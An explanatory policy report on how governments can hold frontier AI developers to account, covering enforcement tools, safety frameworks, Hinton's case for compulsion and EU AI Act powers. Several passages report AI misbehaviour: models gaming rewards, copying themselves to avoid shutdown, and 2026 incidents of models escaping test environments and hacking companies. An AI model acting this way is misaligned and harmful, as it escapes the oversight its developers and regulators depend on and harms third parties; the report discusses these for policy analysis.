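# How governments can hold frontier AI developers to account: enforcement tools and the choice between regulating training, deployment and liability

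## What does it mean to hold an AI developer to account?

To hold an AI developer to account is to make it explain its conduct to an authority that can judge that conduct and impose consequences. This report is about the developers of frontier AI, which usually means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, from writing software to summarising medical research. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments have only recently begun trying to hold these companies to account. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each have a law covering frontier models, though many of the duties in the American laws do not start until 2027 or 2028.

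Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, trace this use of the word "frontier" to a July 2023 white paper they wrote with a large group of co-authors. It referred to highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or by evading human control. Legislators needed a measurable criterion and chose the amount of computation used in training. California's statute, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same number. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would take about three million years to reach it. Anderljung and Korinek accept this kind of threshold as a first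 step, but they call computation only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for the risk.

### From training to harm

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds text and other data through thousands of chips, and a program adjusts the numbers little by little until the model performs well. Further rounds of training shape how the model answers and what it refuses to do.

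The developer tests the model during development, and more heavily towards the end. Some tests measure quality, and others check for dangers, such as whether the model can find unknown vulnerabilities in software or whether it tries to get around the controls on it. Passing these tests doesn't rule out abilities that nobody has found yet. Anderljung and Korinek point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered that asking it to think step by step brought out abilities nobody had seen.

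A company's own staff and systems can start using a model well before the public hears of it, often to write code or help with research on the next model. Ordinary legal terms tend not to cover this internal deployment. California's statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't count as deployed. The legislators dealt with this by adding separate duties on internal use, including duties that cover the risk of a model circumventing the company's oversight.

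Developers release models in two ways. Most keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, so they can still change the model or switch it off. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter them, and nobody can then take the model back. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models with less than $200 worth of technical resources.

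After a model's release, other businesses build products on it and people use those products. The EU's terms for the parties involved are easy to confuse. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that in EU law a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, while the company that develops a model and distributes it under its own brand is the "provider". Harm can come from a malicious user, a malfunctioning model or a thief who copies the weights, and the last two can happen before release.

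A government can step in at several points in a model's development and use. It can demand notice or permission before a large training run, ask for test results while the model is still inside the company, hold up a release, order a model off the market, prosecute the user, or leave injured people to sue. Acting later gives it better evidence of what the model can do, but some of the damage may already be done. Aviation is regulated at several stages. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules govern who may fly it, how mechanics maintain it and where it may land. Anderljung and Korinek want the same approach for frontier AI, though they accept that rules on use can handle a good deal, since many harmful uses are already crimes.

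### A standard, information and a consequence

In political science, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, put more emphasis on standards. In their account, some actors have a right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Together, these accounts imply that holding an AI developer to account requires a standard to meet, information about whether the developer met it, and a consequence if it did not.

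Suppose a developer has publicly promised to test every new model, before release, for whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A rival then launches something impressive, and the developer skips the test and releases its model on schedule.

If there is only the promise, nothing happens, because nobody outside the company knows that the test described on its website is missing. Now suppose an employee tells a journalist. There is now both a standard and information, but if no authority can act on them, the company gets a week of bad press and may well conclude that this harms it less than a delay would. The US government was in a similar position in early 2024. An executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked a year later, required developers to report on their largest models. Yet Anderljung and Korinek thought it unclear what, if anything, the government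 could do if the Commerce Department learned that a developer was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The powers it might have used existed for other purposes.

A large fine does not help either if the authority cannot check what happens inside the company, because outsiders cannot tell when a developer has skipped a test. The law firm Akerman finds roughly this gap in the California and New York laws, because neither state yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own safety plan.

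In the remaining case, an authority has inspectors and can impose fines, and its inspectors establish that nobody ran the virus test. But no law required the test, and the company never promised to run it. Any penalty would be arbitrary, and a court would probably strike it down. Grant and Keohane argue more generally that information and sanctions are necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because both presuppose some agreement about how to judge the use of power and who is entitled to judge it.

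Grant and Keohane distinguish between answering to the people who entrusted you with power and answering to the people your decisions affect. A developer's board already answers to the investors who appointed it. The people who would die in an engineered epidemic had no part in appointing the board or funding the company, so their claim has to rest on being affected. A government is the obvious body to press that claim for them.

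Two of Bovens's refinements matter for AI. The first is that accountability requires more than transparency, although people often treat the words as synonyms. A developer that publishes three hundred pages about a new model is still not accountable if no particular body has the job of reading them and asking questions. The second is that the body that finds a fault need not be the one that punishes it. Ombudsmen and audit offices often have no power to impose sanctions but still get results, because they report to someone who does. In California, for example, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

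Grant and Keohane argue that accountability always operates after the fact, even though the prospect of a sanction can deter people beforehand. In their example of the American presidency, impeachment is a form of accountability but the veto is not, because it stops a decision from taking effect. (Bovens uses the term more loosely and counts a veto among the possible consequences.) When a harm could kill thousands of people, an authority can punish the breach of a rule instead of waiting for the harm. For example, it might punish a developer for skipping a required test of whether its model could help someone make a virus, years before any such virus exists.

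### What governments can use

Enforcement is what an authority does to detect, stop and penalize breaches of a rule. The tools below differ mostly in who can use them and how early they take effect.

| Tool | What it does | Who uses it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information order | Compels a developer to hand over documents and answer questions | A regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office | Either |
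| Inspection or model evaluation | Lets outsiders examine records, or the model itself | A regulator, or experts it appoints | Mostly before |
| Incident report | Obliges a developer to tell the government about a serious failure | Developers file it; a regulator or emergency agency receives it | After a failure, ideally before a worse one |
| Fine | Takes money for breaking a rule | The Commission in the EU; a court, at an attorney general's request, in US states | After a breach, with or without harm |
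| Court injunction | Orders someone to do a thing or stop doing it | A judge, at the request of a government or a private party | Either |
| Order to restrict or withdraw a model | Limits who can get the model, or takes it off the market | A regulator with that specific power, such as the Commission | Either |
| Licence | Forbids an activity until an authority has approved it | A specialist regulator, as in aviation | Before |
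| Export control | Forbids sending a technology abroad without permission | A national trade authority, such as the US Commerce Department | Before |
| Exclusion from government contracts | Stops public bodies from buying from the company | Government purchasing departments | Either |
| Civil damages | Makes a company pay for harm it caused | Injured people, through the courts | After, though the threat works earlier |

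Registration is easy to confuse with licensing because a company that does not register may be barred from operating. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, under a provision in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Illinois has a similar rule. Both states require the company to file and pay a fee, but neither requires an official to find the model safe first, as a licence would.

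### When a promise becomes a duty

In July 2023, at the White House's invitation, the leaders of seven AI companies voluntarily committed to a set of safety practices. Developers have also published their own plans, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These documents are generally called safety frameworks, and they set out how a developer plans to assess and limit severe risks from its models.

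A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment, miss its deadlines or drop it, usually with no consequence worse than embarrassment. Consumer protection law might apply to a flatly false public claim, but that is a different offence from failing to run a test the company had promised. A legal duty still binds a company that changes its mind, and it also binds competitors that never promised anything. This wider coverage mattered to California's legislators, who noted in the statute that the major developers already had frameworks but found that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

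Voluntary commitments and legal obligations can exist side by side. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models by May 2026, and that Meta had not. Signing is voluntary, but the code is guidance on how to meet obligations in the EU AI Act, which apply to Meta whether or not it signs.

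American states use a hybrid, in which the legislature creates the duty and the company writes most of its content. Since January 2026, California has required large developers, those with revenues above $500 million a year, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), takes effect in January 2027. It is slightly stricter on paper, because developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework duty in Illinois starts in January 2028, together with a yearly independent audit.

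The case for letting companies write their own rules is mainly about knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers hold much of the relevant expertise and that the technology moves fast enough for premature rules to lock in bad policy. It proposes that the government let companies design their own safety practices, check what they say about them, and collect evidence for better laws later. This is a reasonable argument for a first law. The drawback is that the standard is only as high as the company sets it, and an audit does not raise it. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the Illinois audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

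The laws limit this freedom. The California statute lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the security of the weights and the use of outside assessors, and it forbids materially false statements about compliance. So a developer can no longer skip the virus test while still listing it on its website. But it seems free to remove the test from the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

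For the riskiest models, Anderljung and Korinek would require the company to give a regulator a "safety case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The regulator examines the evidence and decides, so the company can't escape accountability by rewriting its own plan. But the government then needs people who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one, and Anderljung and Korinek judged that the industry had far more of that expertise than the regulator.

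## Why does Geoffrey Hinton say governments must compel AI companies?

A law that lets developers write their own safety plans relies on them wanting to write good ones. Geoffrey Hinton thinks competition will stop them from doing enough. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he left Google in May 2023 because he wanted to speak freely about the risks.

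His argument for compulsion is spread over a paper and several years of interviews, speeches and open letters. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI could do enormous harm, and people could lose control of it for good.
2. Safety work costs money and computing power, and companies chasing profit will spend less on it than the danger warrants.
3. A company that holds back alone falls behind, and its rivals carry on anyway, so the danger hardly shrinks.
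4. Companies will therefore spend enough only if governments make all of them do it.

### The premises in Hinton's own words

The fullest account of the danger is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper with 25 authors that went online in October 2023 and appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024. It describes several ways in which people could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals on their own. Developers train a model partly by rewarding good results, but the reward never captures everything they want, so the model may learn to satisfy only the reward's literal terms. A capable system with the wrong goal could then collect money, win the trust of influential people, or copy itself onto many servers so that nobody can switch it off. People might also hand over control voluntarily. If AI is faster and cheaper than staff,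 a company or an army that insists on human checks will fall behind one that doesn't.

According to Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*, Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI leading to human extinction within three decades, up from his earlier estimate of 10%.

The danger became more concrete in the summer of 2026. According to Fortune (2026), two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, used an unknown software flaw to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with stolen credentials. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports later disclosures that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing, Google's had hacked three companies, and one of Meta's had hacked another company.

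Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, a Guardian interview from November, reports Hinton's warning that a large incident, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems, could come this year or next. *AI教父辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview from 凤凰网, adds that Hinton likens the Hugging Face break-in to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. He fears that a Chernobyl will follow, in which hackers use AI to attack a power grid or the banks. That would be people misusing a tool, so the example has little bearing on loss of control. But most of the damage would still fall on people outside the company that built the model, and the rest of the argument depends only on that.

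In his 2024 Nobel *Banquet speech*, Hinton said that companies motivated by short-term profits would not make safety their top priority. He had said that June, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, that companies should devote 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources to studying how AI might escape human control, and that none seemed close to doing so. He gave OpenAI as an example, saying that its co-founder Ilya Sutskever left because he wanted significant resources for safety while the chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted profits. In the November 2026 interview, he also criticised Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. He thinks these men understand the danger but neglect it because they are competing.

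None of this measures what companies spend on safety. Bengio and colleagues report that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, but publications are a poor guide to company budgets. The second premise rests mainly on what one would expect a profit-seeking company to do, and on Hinton's knowledge of the people involved.

Hinton has better evidence for the third premise because he watched it happen. Google had chatbots before ChatGPT and used them internally, but it didn't release them because it didn't want to risk its good reputation on a chatbot that might say prejudiced things. Then OpenAI built something as good, partly on Google's published research, and gave it to Microsoft, so Google joined the race. Hinton said in 2024 that if any one of the big companies pulled out, the others would keep going.

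People inside the companies seem to see the same problem. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that a July 2026 letter had 1,134 signatories, all at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.

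Hinton's conclusion follows from the AI race. In the BBC interview he said only government regulation could force big companies to do more safety research. In the June 2024 interview he was more hopeful about the companies' reaction: "I'm not sure they would object if all of them had to do it."

### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why that last remark is plausible, even though companies usually lobby against costly rules. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to invest in safety or skimp on it. The invented numbers below are each company's earnings after paying for any safety work.

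| | B invests | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| **A skimps** | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Suppose you run company A. If B invests in safety, you earn 6 by investing and 8 by skimping, because skimping gets your model to customers first. If B skimps, you earn 2 by investing and 4 by skimping. You earn 2 more by skimping whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both companies skimp and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had invested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither manager is greedy or blind to the danger.

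If a government fines companies that skimp, a company that skimps faces an expected penalty, *p*, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Skimping then earns 8 − *p* if the rival invests and 4 − *p* if the rival skimps, while investing still earns 6 and 2. Investing is therefore the better choice in both cases once *p* is above 2. An authority that catches one offender in four would need a fine above 8.

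With that penalty in place, both companies invest, and each earns 6 instead of the 4 it earned without the rule. Neither pays a fine. A company might therefore welcome a rule that costs it money. But if the rule binds only A, then A invests while B skimps, and A's earnings fall from 4 to 2. A sensible manager at A would support the rule if it bound both companies and oppose it if it bound only A.

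A promise alone does not change the payoffs in the game. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes a White House accord of September 2026 in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia committed to voluntary safety measures, with no formal way to enforce them. In the game, a company that has signed such an accord still gains 2 by breaking it, unless the breach damages its reputation.

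The game leaves out repeated competition, which could change the result. Real companies compete again with each new model, so one that skimps on safety today can expect its rival to do the same tomorrow. That threat can stop both from skimping without a government. But each has to be able to see what the other is doing, which is hard when the skimping happens inside a laboratory, and neither can believe that its next model will win the race permanently. An agreement between companies also faces a legal obstacle. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading companies agree on shared safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast they advance, but Wood reports that he conceded this would need government support, including waivers of antitrust law.

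The table also omits everyone outside the two companies. Suppose both companies could skimp and earn 7 each, because the public bears nearly all the harm. A rule that made both invest would reduce each company's earnings by 1, so both would lobby against it, although the public would need it just as much. Hinton's guess that companies wouldn't object assumes they are stuck in a race that hurts them too. The case for compelling them holds either way, and is arguably stronger when the race doesn't hurt them.

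### From research budgets to approval before release

Hinton's demands have changed a good deal since 2023. The best-known request in the paper with Bengio is that large technology companies and public funders put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. This request was not legally binding. In the June 2024 interview, Hinton doubted that companies would voluntarily set aside such a share of their computing, but thought it might be feasible if all of them had to.

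The *Science* version also says governments should require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors deep access from the start of a model's development. They should hold developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Developers should bear the burden of proof and have to submit a safety case. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments should be ready to license development or halt it. Bengio and colleagues wanted strict requirements to take effect automatically when models reached certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slowed, so that people who disagreed about the future could still agree on the law.

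In October 2025 Hinton went further and backed a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The statement, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. This seems inconsistent with Hinton's remark on the podcast One Decision that he saw no chance of stopping AI development and put his hope in making a superintelligent system benevolent. But he could support a ban without expecting it to happen, and this one would not cover ordinary AI.

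At a UN event in Geneva in April 2026, Hinton compared AI to a very fast car with no steering wheel, and he wanted regulation to supply one (Okic, *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*). In September he called Amodei's plea for slower progress sensible. That month he also signed a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems. In the letter, the Forum asked for independent evaluators inside every frontier company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

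虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of an October podcast interview, reports that Hinton also wants frontier AI to go through something like the approval process for medicines, in which the company has to convince an independent regulator before it can sell the product. He thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare.

A week later, he and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. Until it exists, they want developers to isolate these models, if necessary by disconnecting them from the internet. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that developers would report every containment failure to the body, which would eventually publish the reports. Hinton had been making the letter's argument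 against relying on voluntary commitments since 2024. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a similar board. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

By the Guardian interview in November his list was mandatory safety tests for frontier models, evaluation by third parties, and common standards across countries.

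Hinton's emphasis has shifted from making companies spend a set share of their budget on safety to making them win approval before release. That is probably an improvement. A spending rule is easy to state, but companies would relabel ordinary engineering as safety work, and one that spent a third of its budget on safety could still produce an unsafe model. Approval would depend on whether the model itself is safe. The *Science* paper already put the burden of proof on developers, so approval before release is less of a new position than the Chinese summary suggests. The change is mainly in timing, because the paper reserved licensing for exceptionally capable future systems and Hinton now wants something like it for frontier products soon.

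All of these rules would work in the two-company game, provided that the penalty for skimping is more than 2. So would a limit on training, or damages that a court awards after an accident. The incentive argument is therefore a reason to have some binding rule, but it doesn't help governments choose which one. Hinton himself told LBC, a British radio station, in 2025 that it remained unclear how to regulate AI effectively.

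### Would companies be careful anyway?

A penalty can also come from outside government. A company that ships a dangerous model may lose customers, face lawsuits and struggle to hire. If the total expected penalty is above 2, the dilemma disappears and no new law is necessary.

Google's early caution with chatbots shows that concern for reputation can hold a company back. Fear of embarrassment restrained Google while it was ahead, but not after a rival took the risk and prospered. Reputation may restrain companies least when all of them are skimping on safety, because no single company then looks unusually bad.

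Still, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators before any law required it, and OpenAI has made a similar pledge. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that no company will ever do more than its rivals. The defensible claim is that companies spend less on safety than they would if they were sure their rivals were spending too. David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor who once led an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, believes the companies see it this way. He told Vennavally-Rao that they are scared of losing control of their models and would all prefer "some standard regulatory oversight of the whole industry".

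Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He has argued that the recent security incidents are mainly engineering failures and don't point to an existential risk. If he is right, companies have a good reason to fix them, since few customers want an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers. But governments regulate chemical plants even though leaks there are also engineering failures.

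Commercial pressure does least to prevent the rare, enormous harms that worry Hinton most. A developer loses business when its model deletes a customer's files, so it will work hard to prevent that without being told to. But if its model caused an epidemic or shut down banks for a week, the developer would bear only a small part of the losses, because they would exceed anything it could pay.

### Can governments do this well?

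A bad rule may do more damage than a company that skimps on safety. An authority might demand the wrong tests, or write rules that suit the companies it is supposed to watch. In the game, companies are penalized precisely for skimping, but a real law can penalize them only for breaking the requirements it sets out. If those requirements are for paperwork, companies will produce it without making their models any safer.

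Hinton and his co-authors concede that it is unclear whether governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI systems. For that reason, they would put the burden of proof on developers, who know their own systems best. They also call for far more funding and talent than almost any current plan would provide, because someone still has to judge what the developers submit.

Regulatory capture is also a concern. Common Dreams reports that industry lobbying put loopholes into the EU's AI Act, which rights advocates called a failure, and Duvenaud warns that evaluators must also avoid being "politically captured". A rule that binds everyone can also favor large companies because small competitors can't afford to comply. Bengio and colleagues try to limit this by aiming the heaviest scrutiny at the few most powerful systems and sparing small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

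Governments can also hinder safety. Until October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing.

In a University of Oxford (2024) press release for the *Science* paper, one of Hinton's co-authors answers the objection that regulation stifles innovation by saying that there are more regulations on sandwich shops than on AI companies. That comparison doesn't show that rules for AI would be cheap or well designed. The better reply is that the objection matters for choosing the kind of rule. An authority with weak expertise can still require incident reports and punish companies for lying, and it might do so for years before it could competently approve or refuse a model.

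Hinton isn't especially confident that governments will act in time. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reports that he warned in November that it may take a serious incident before anyone regulates AI properly.

### How much depends on a guess?

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use for training. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he dismissed Hinton's 10–20% figure in September 2026 as "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Huang has an obvious interest in the matter, but he has a point about the figure. Hinton had largely conceded it earlier that month, when he told Australian radio that estimates come from instinct and that the honest range is well above 1% and well below 99%.

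Hinton replied to Huang that he wasn't predicting anything specific. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison shows why a risk can matter before anyone has measured it well. But the 10% is an assumption, and the number is in dispute. The comparison also leaves out what you would lose by staying at home, and Hinton thinks AI is too valuable in medicine, science and education to give up.

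The argument for a binding rule holds even if the risk is much lower than 10%. If a company's choices put outsiders at serious risk and it won't have to compensate them, it will take too much of that risk, whether the true figure is 2% or 20%. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. But the size of the risk matters a great deal in choosing the rule, and Hinton's range is so wide that people who want very different rules can all claim to be reasonable. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might be content with tests and incident reports, while someone who puts it at 50% would probably want to stop the most advanced training altogether.

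His latest warning is easier to check. If AI has not helped to black out a power grid or a financial system by the end of 2027, Huang can cite that as another wrong prediction. The summer's break-ins support Hinton's case. He told the Guardian in October that people used to dismiss the idea of rogue AI agents talking to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

### Would rivals abroad gain?

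A national law binds only the companies that the country can reach. Suppose that in the two-company game A is American, B is Chinese, and only A faces a penalty. A invests and earns 2, B skimps and earns 8, and the world still gets a model built by a company that skimped. This is the strongest of the four objections because it uses Hinton's own reasoning about races. Anthropic makes a version of it when it argues for continuing in case China gets there first. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Hinton was unconvinced and firmly in favour of slowing down.

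In the June 2024 interview, he replied that "None of these countries want super intelligence to take over", and that this would force them to coordinate. In effect he is saying that governments are playing a different game. Suppose each government believes that racing ahead alone brings an advantage but also a real chance of losing control of the result, so that the 8 in the table falls to 5. If the other side holds back, holding back scores 6 and racing scores 5. If the other side races, holding back scores 2 and racing scores 4. Each government then does best by matching the other. Each side needs a way to check that the other is really holding back, but no world authority has to impose fines.

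Whether governments race depends on whether they value racing at 5 or 8. A president who thinks loss of control is a fantasy values racing at 8 and races. The weakness of the risk estimates hurts Hinton's case most here, because he needs two rival governments to take those estimates seriously at the same time.

The talks between the United States and China in 2026 offer him limited support. At a White House summit in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Donald Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The two agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails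 and discussed superintelligence, but also that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Euronews' headline the same day was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific result came out a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, it concerns armies, and neither government has said that it will make a developer in its country spend more on safety.

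The two governments are discussing the danger, as Hinton expected, but they have not yet agreed on anything that would stop a race between companies. Until they do, foreign competition is a fair objection to a national rule that imposes a long wait for approval, which could give a rival abroad an advantage of several months. It is a weaker objection to a duty to report incidents or admit auditors, which takes little time and so gives that rival almost no advantage. A country with a large market can also bind some foreign companies by applying its rules to everyone who sells there, as the EU does.

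## What can the European Union do to a developer that breaks its rules?

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. If a provider breaks the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand its documents, examine its model, order the model off the market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission acts through its AI Office and has had these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had asked many questions but had not issued any fines.

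### What a provider has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation.

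The Act does not require a provider to get permission before releasing a model, whereas Hinton wants an approval system like the one for medicines. The Commission can step in if it suspects a breach.

The duty to assess and reduce risks is broad, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider can comply in some other way, but it has to show the Commission that its method is good enough. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that sign and has told the others to expect more questions. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

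These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models launched on or after that date, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Providers of models already on the market by then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, an American law firm's publication. The extra time probably matters little for frontier AI, because developers often replace their best models.

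### From a question to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these don't settle the matter, Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Its first formal letters were titled "Simple request for information", a phrase from EU competition law. Under that law, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer, and only a formal decision obliges it to reply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar escalation under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send a further request if a company doesn't answer, and continued silence can then lead to a fine.

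Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate the model itself if the company's documents and answers leave it unsure, or if its scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also set a minimum speed, so that the company can't comply by providing a connection too slow to use.

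The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. With those logs, the provider could read the evaluators' questions and train the model to handle them well while leaving the rest of its behavior unchanged.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the previous twelve months. This is a problem because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned by doing it for developers, and Christoph already considered the pool of qualified evaluators small. But the regulation doesn't bar people with past contracts, so the Commission can still appoint them after weighing those ties. A provider can object to an expert in writing.

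Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition cases, where companies often promise to change their behaviour and the authority never formally finds that they broke the law.

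A withdrawal order works well against a model that runs on the provider's own computers. If the provider has published the weights, the order can only stop the provider from distributing more copies.

All this can take months, so the implementing regulation adds a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. This is the closest thing in the EU's rules to a power to stop a launch, but it may also be the easiest to challenge in court. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, and a developer's lawyers could argue that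 this does not cover a power to block a product.

Finally, there is the fine. Several commentators have described the ceiling correctly as 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph adds a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for providers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model. That is a mistake. The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the consolidated version of July 2026, has one ceiling for everything: breaking the Act's duties, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, refusing access, and disobeying an order. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. (The lower figures resemble those in Article 99, which deals with companies that mislead national authorities.)

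The single ceiling on fines removes an incentive to hide evidence. If the maximum fine were 1% for hiding documents and 3% for the breach they revealed, a company with damning records would be better off hiding them. The Commission must still fit the fine to the gravity of the offence, so it might well fine a late reply much less than a dangerous release.

### A case from beginning to end

Suppose the developer that skipped its virus test has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and released its model in Europe in January 2027, with a report that described the test as complete.

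In March an employee tells the AI Office that nobody ran the test. The Office requests the records and sets a deadline. The company sends a summary but no data. The Commission now has a separate reason to fine the company, because an incomplete or misleading answer is itself a breach.

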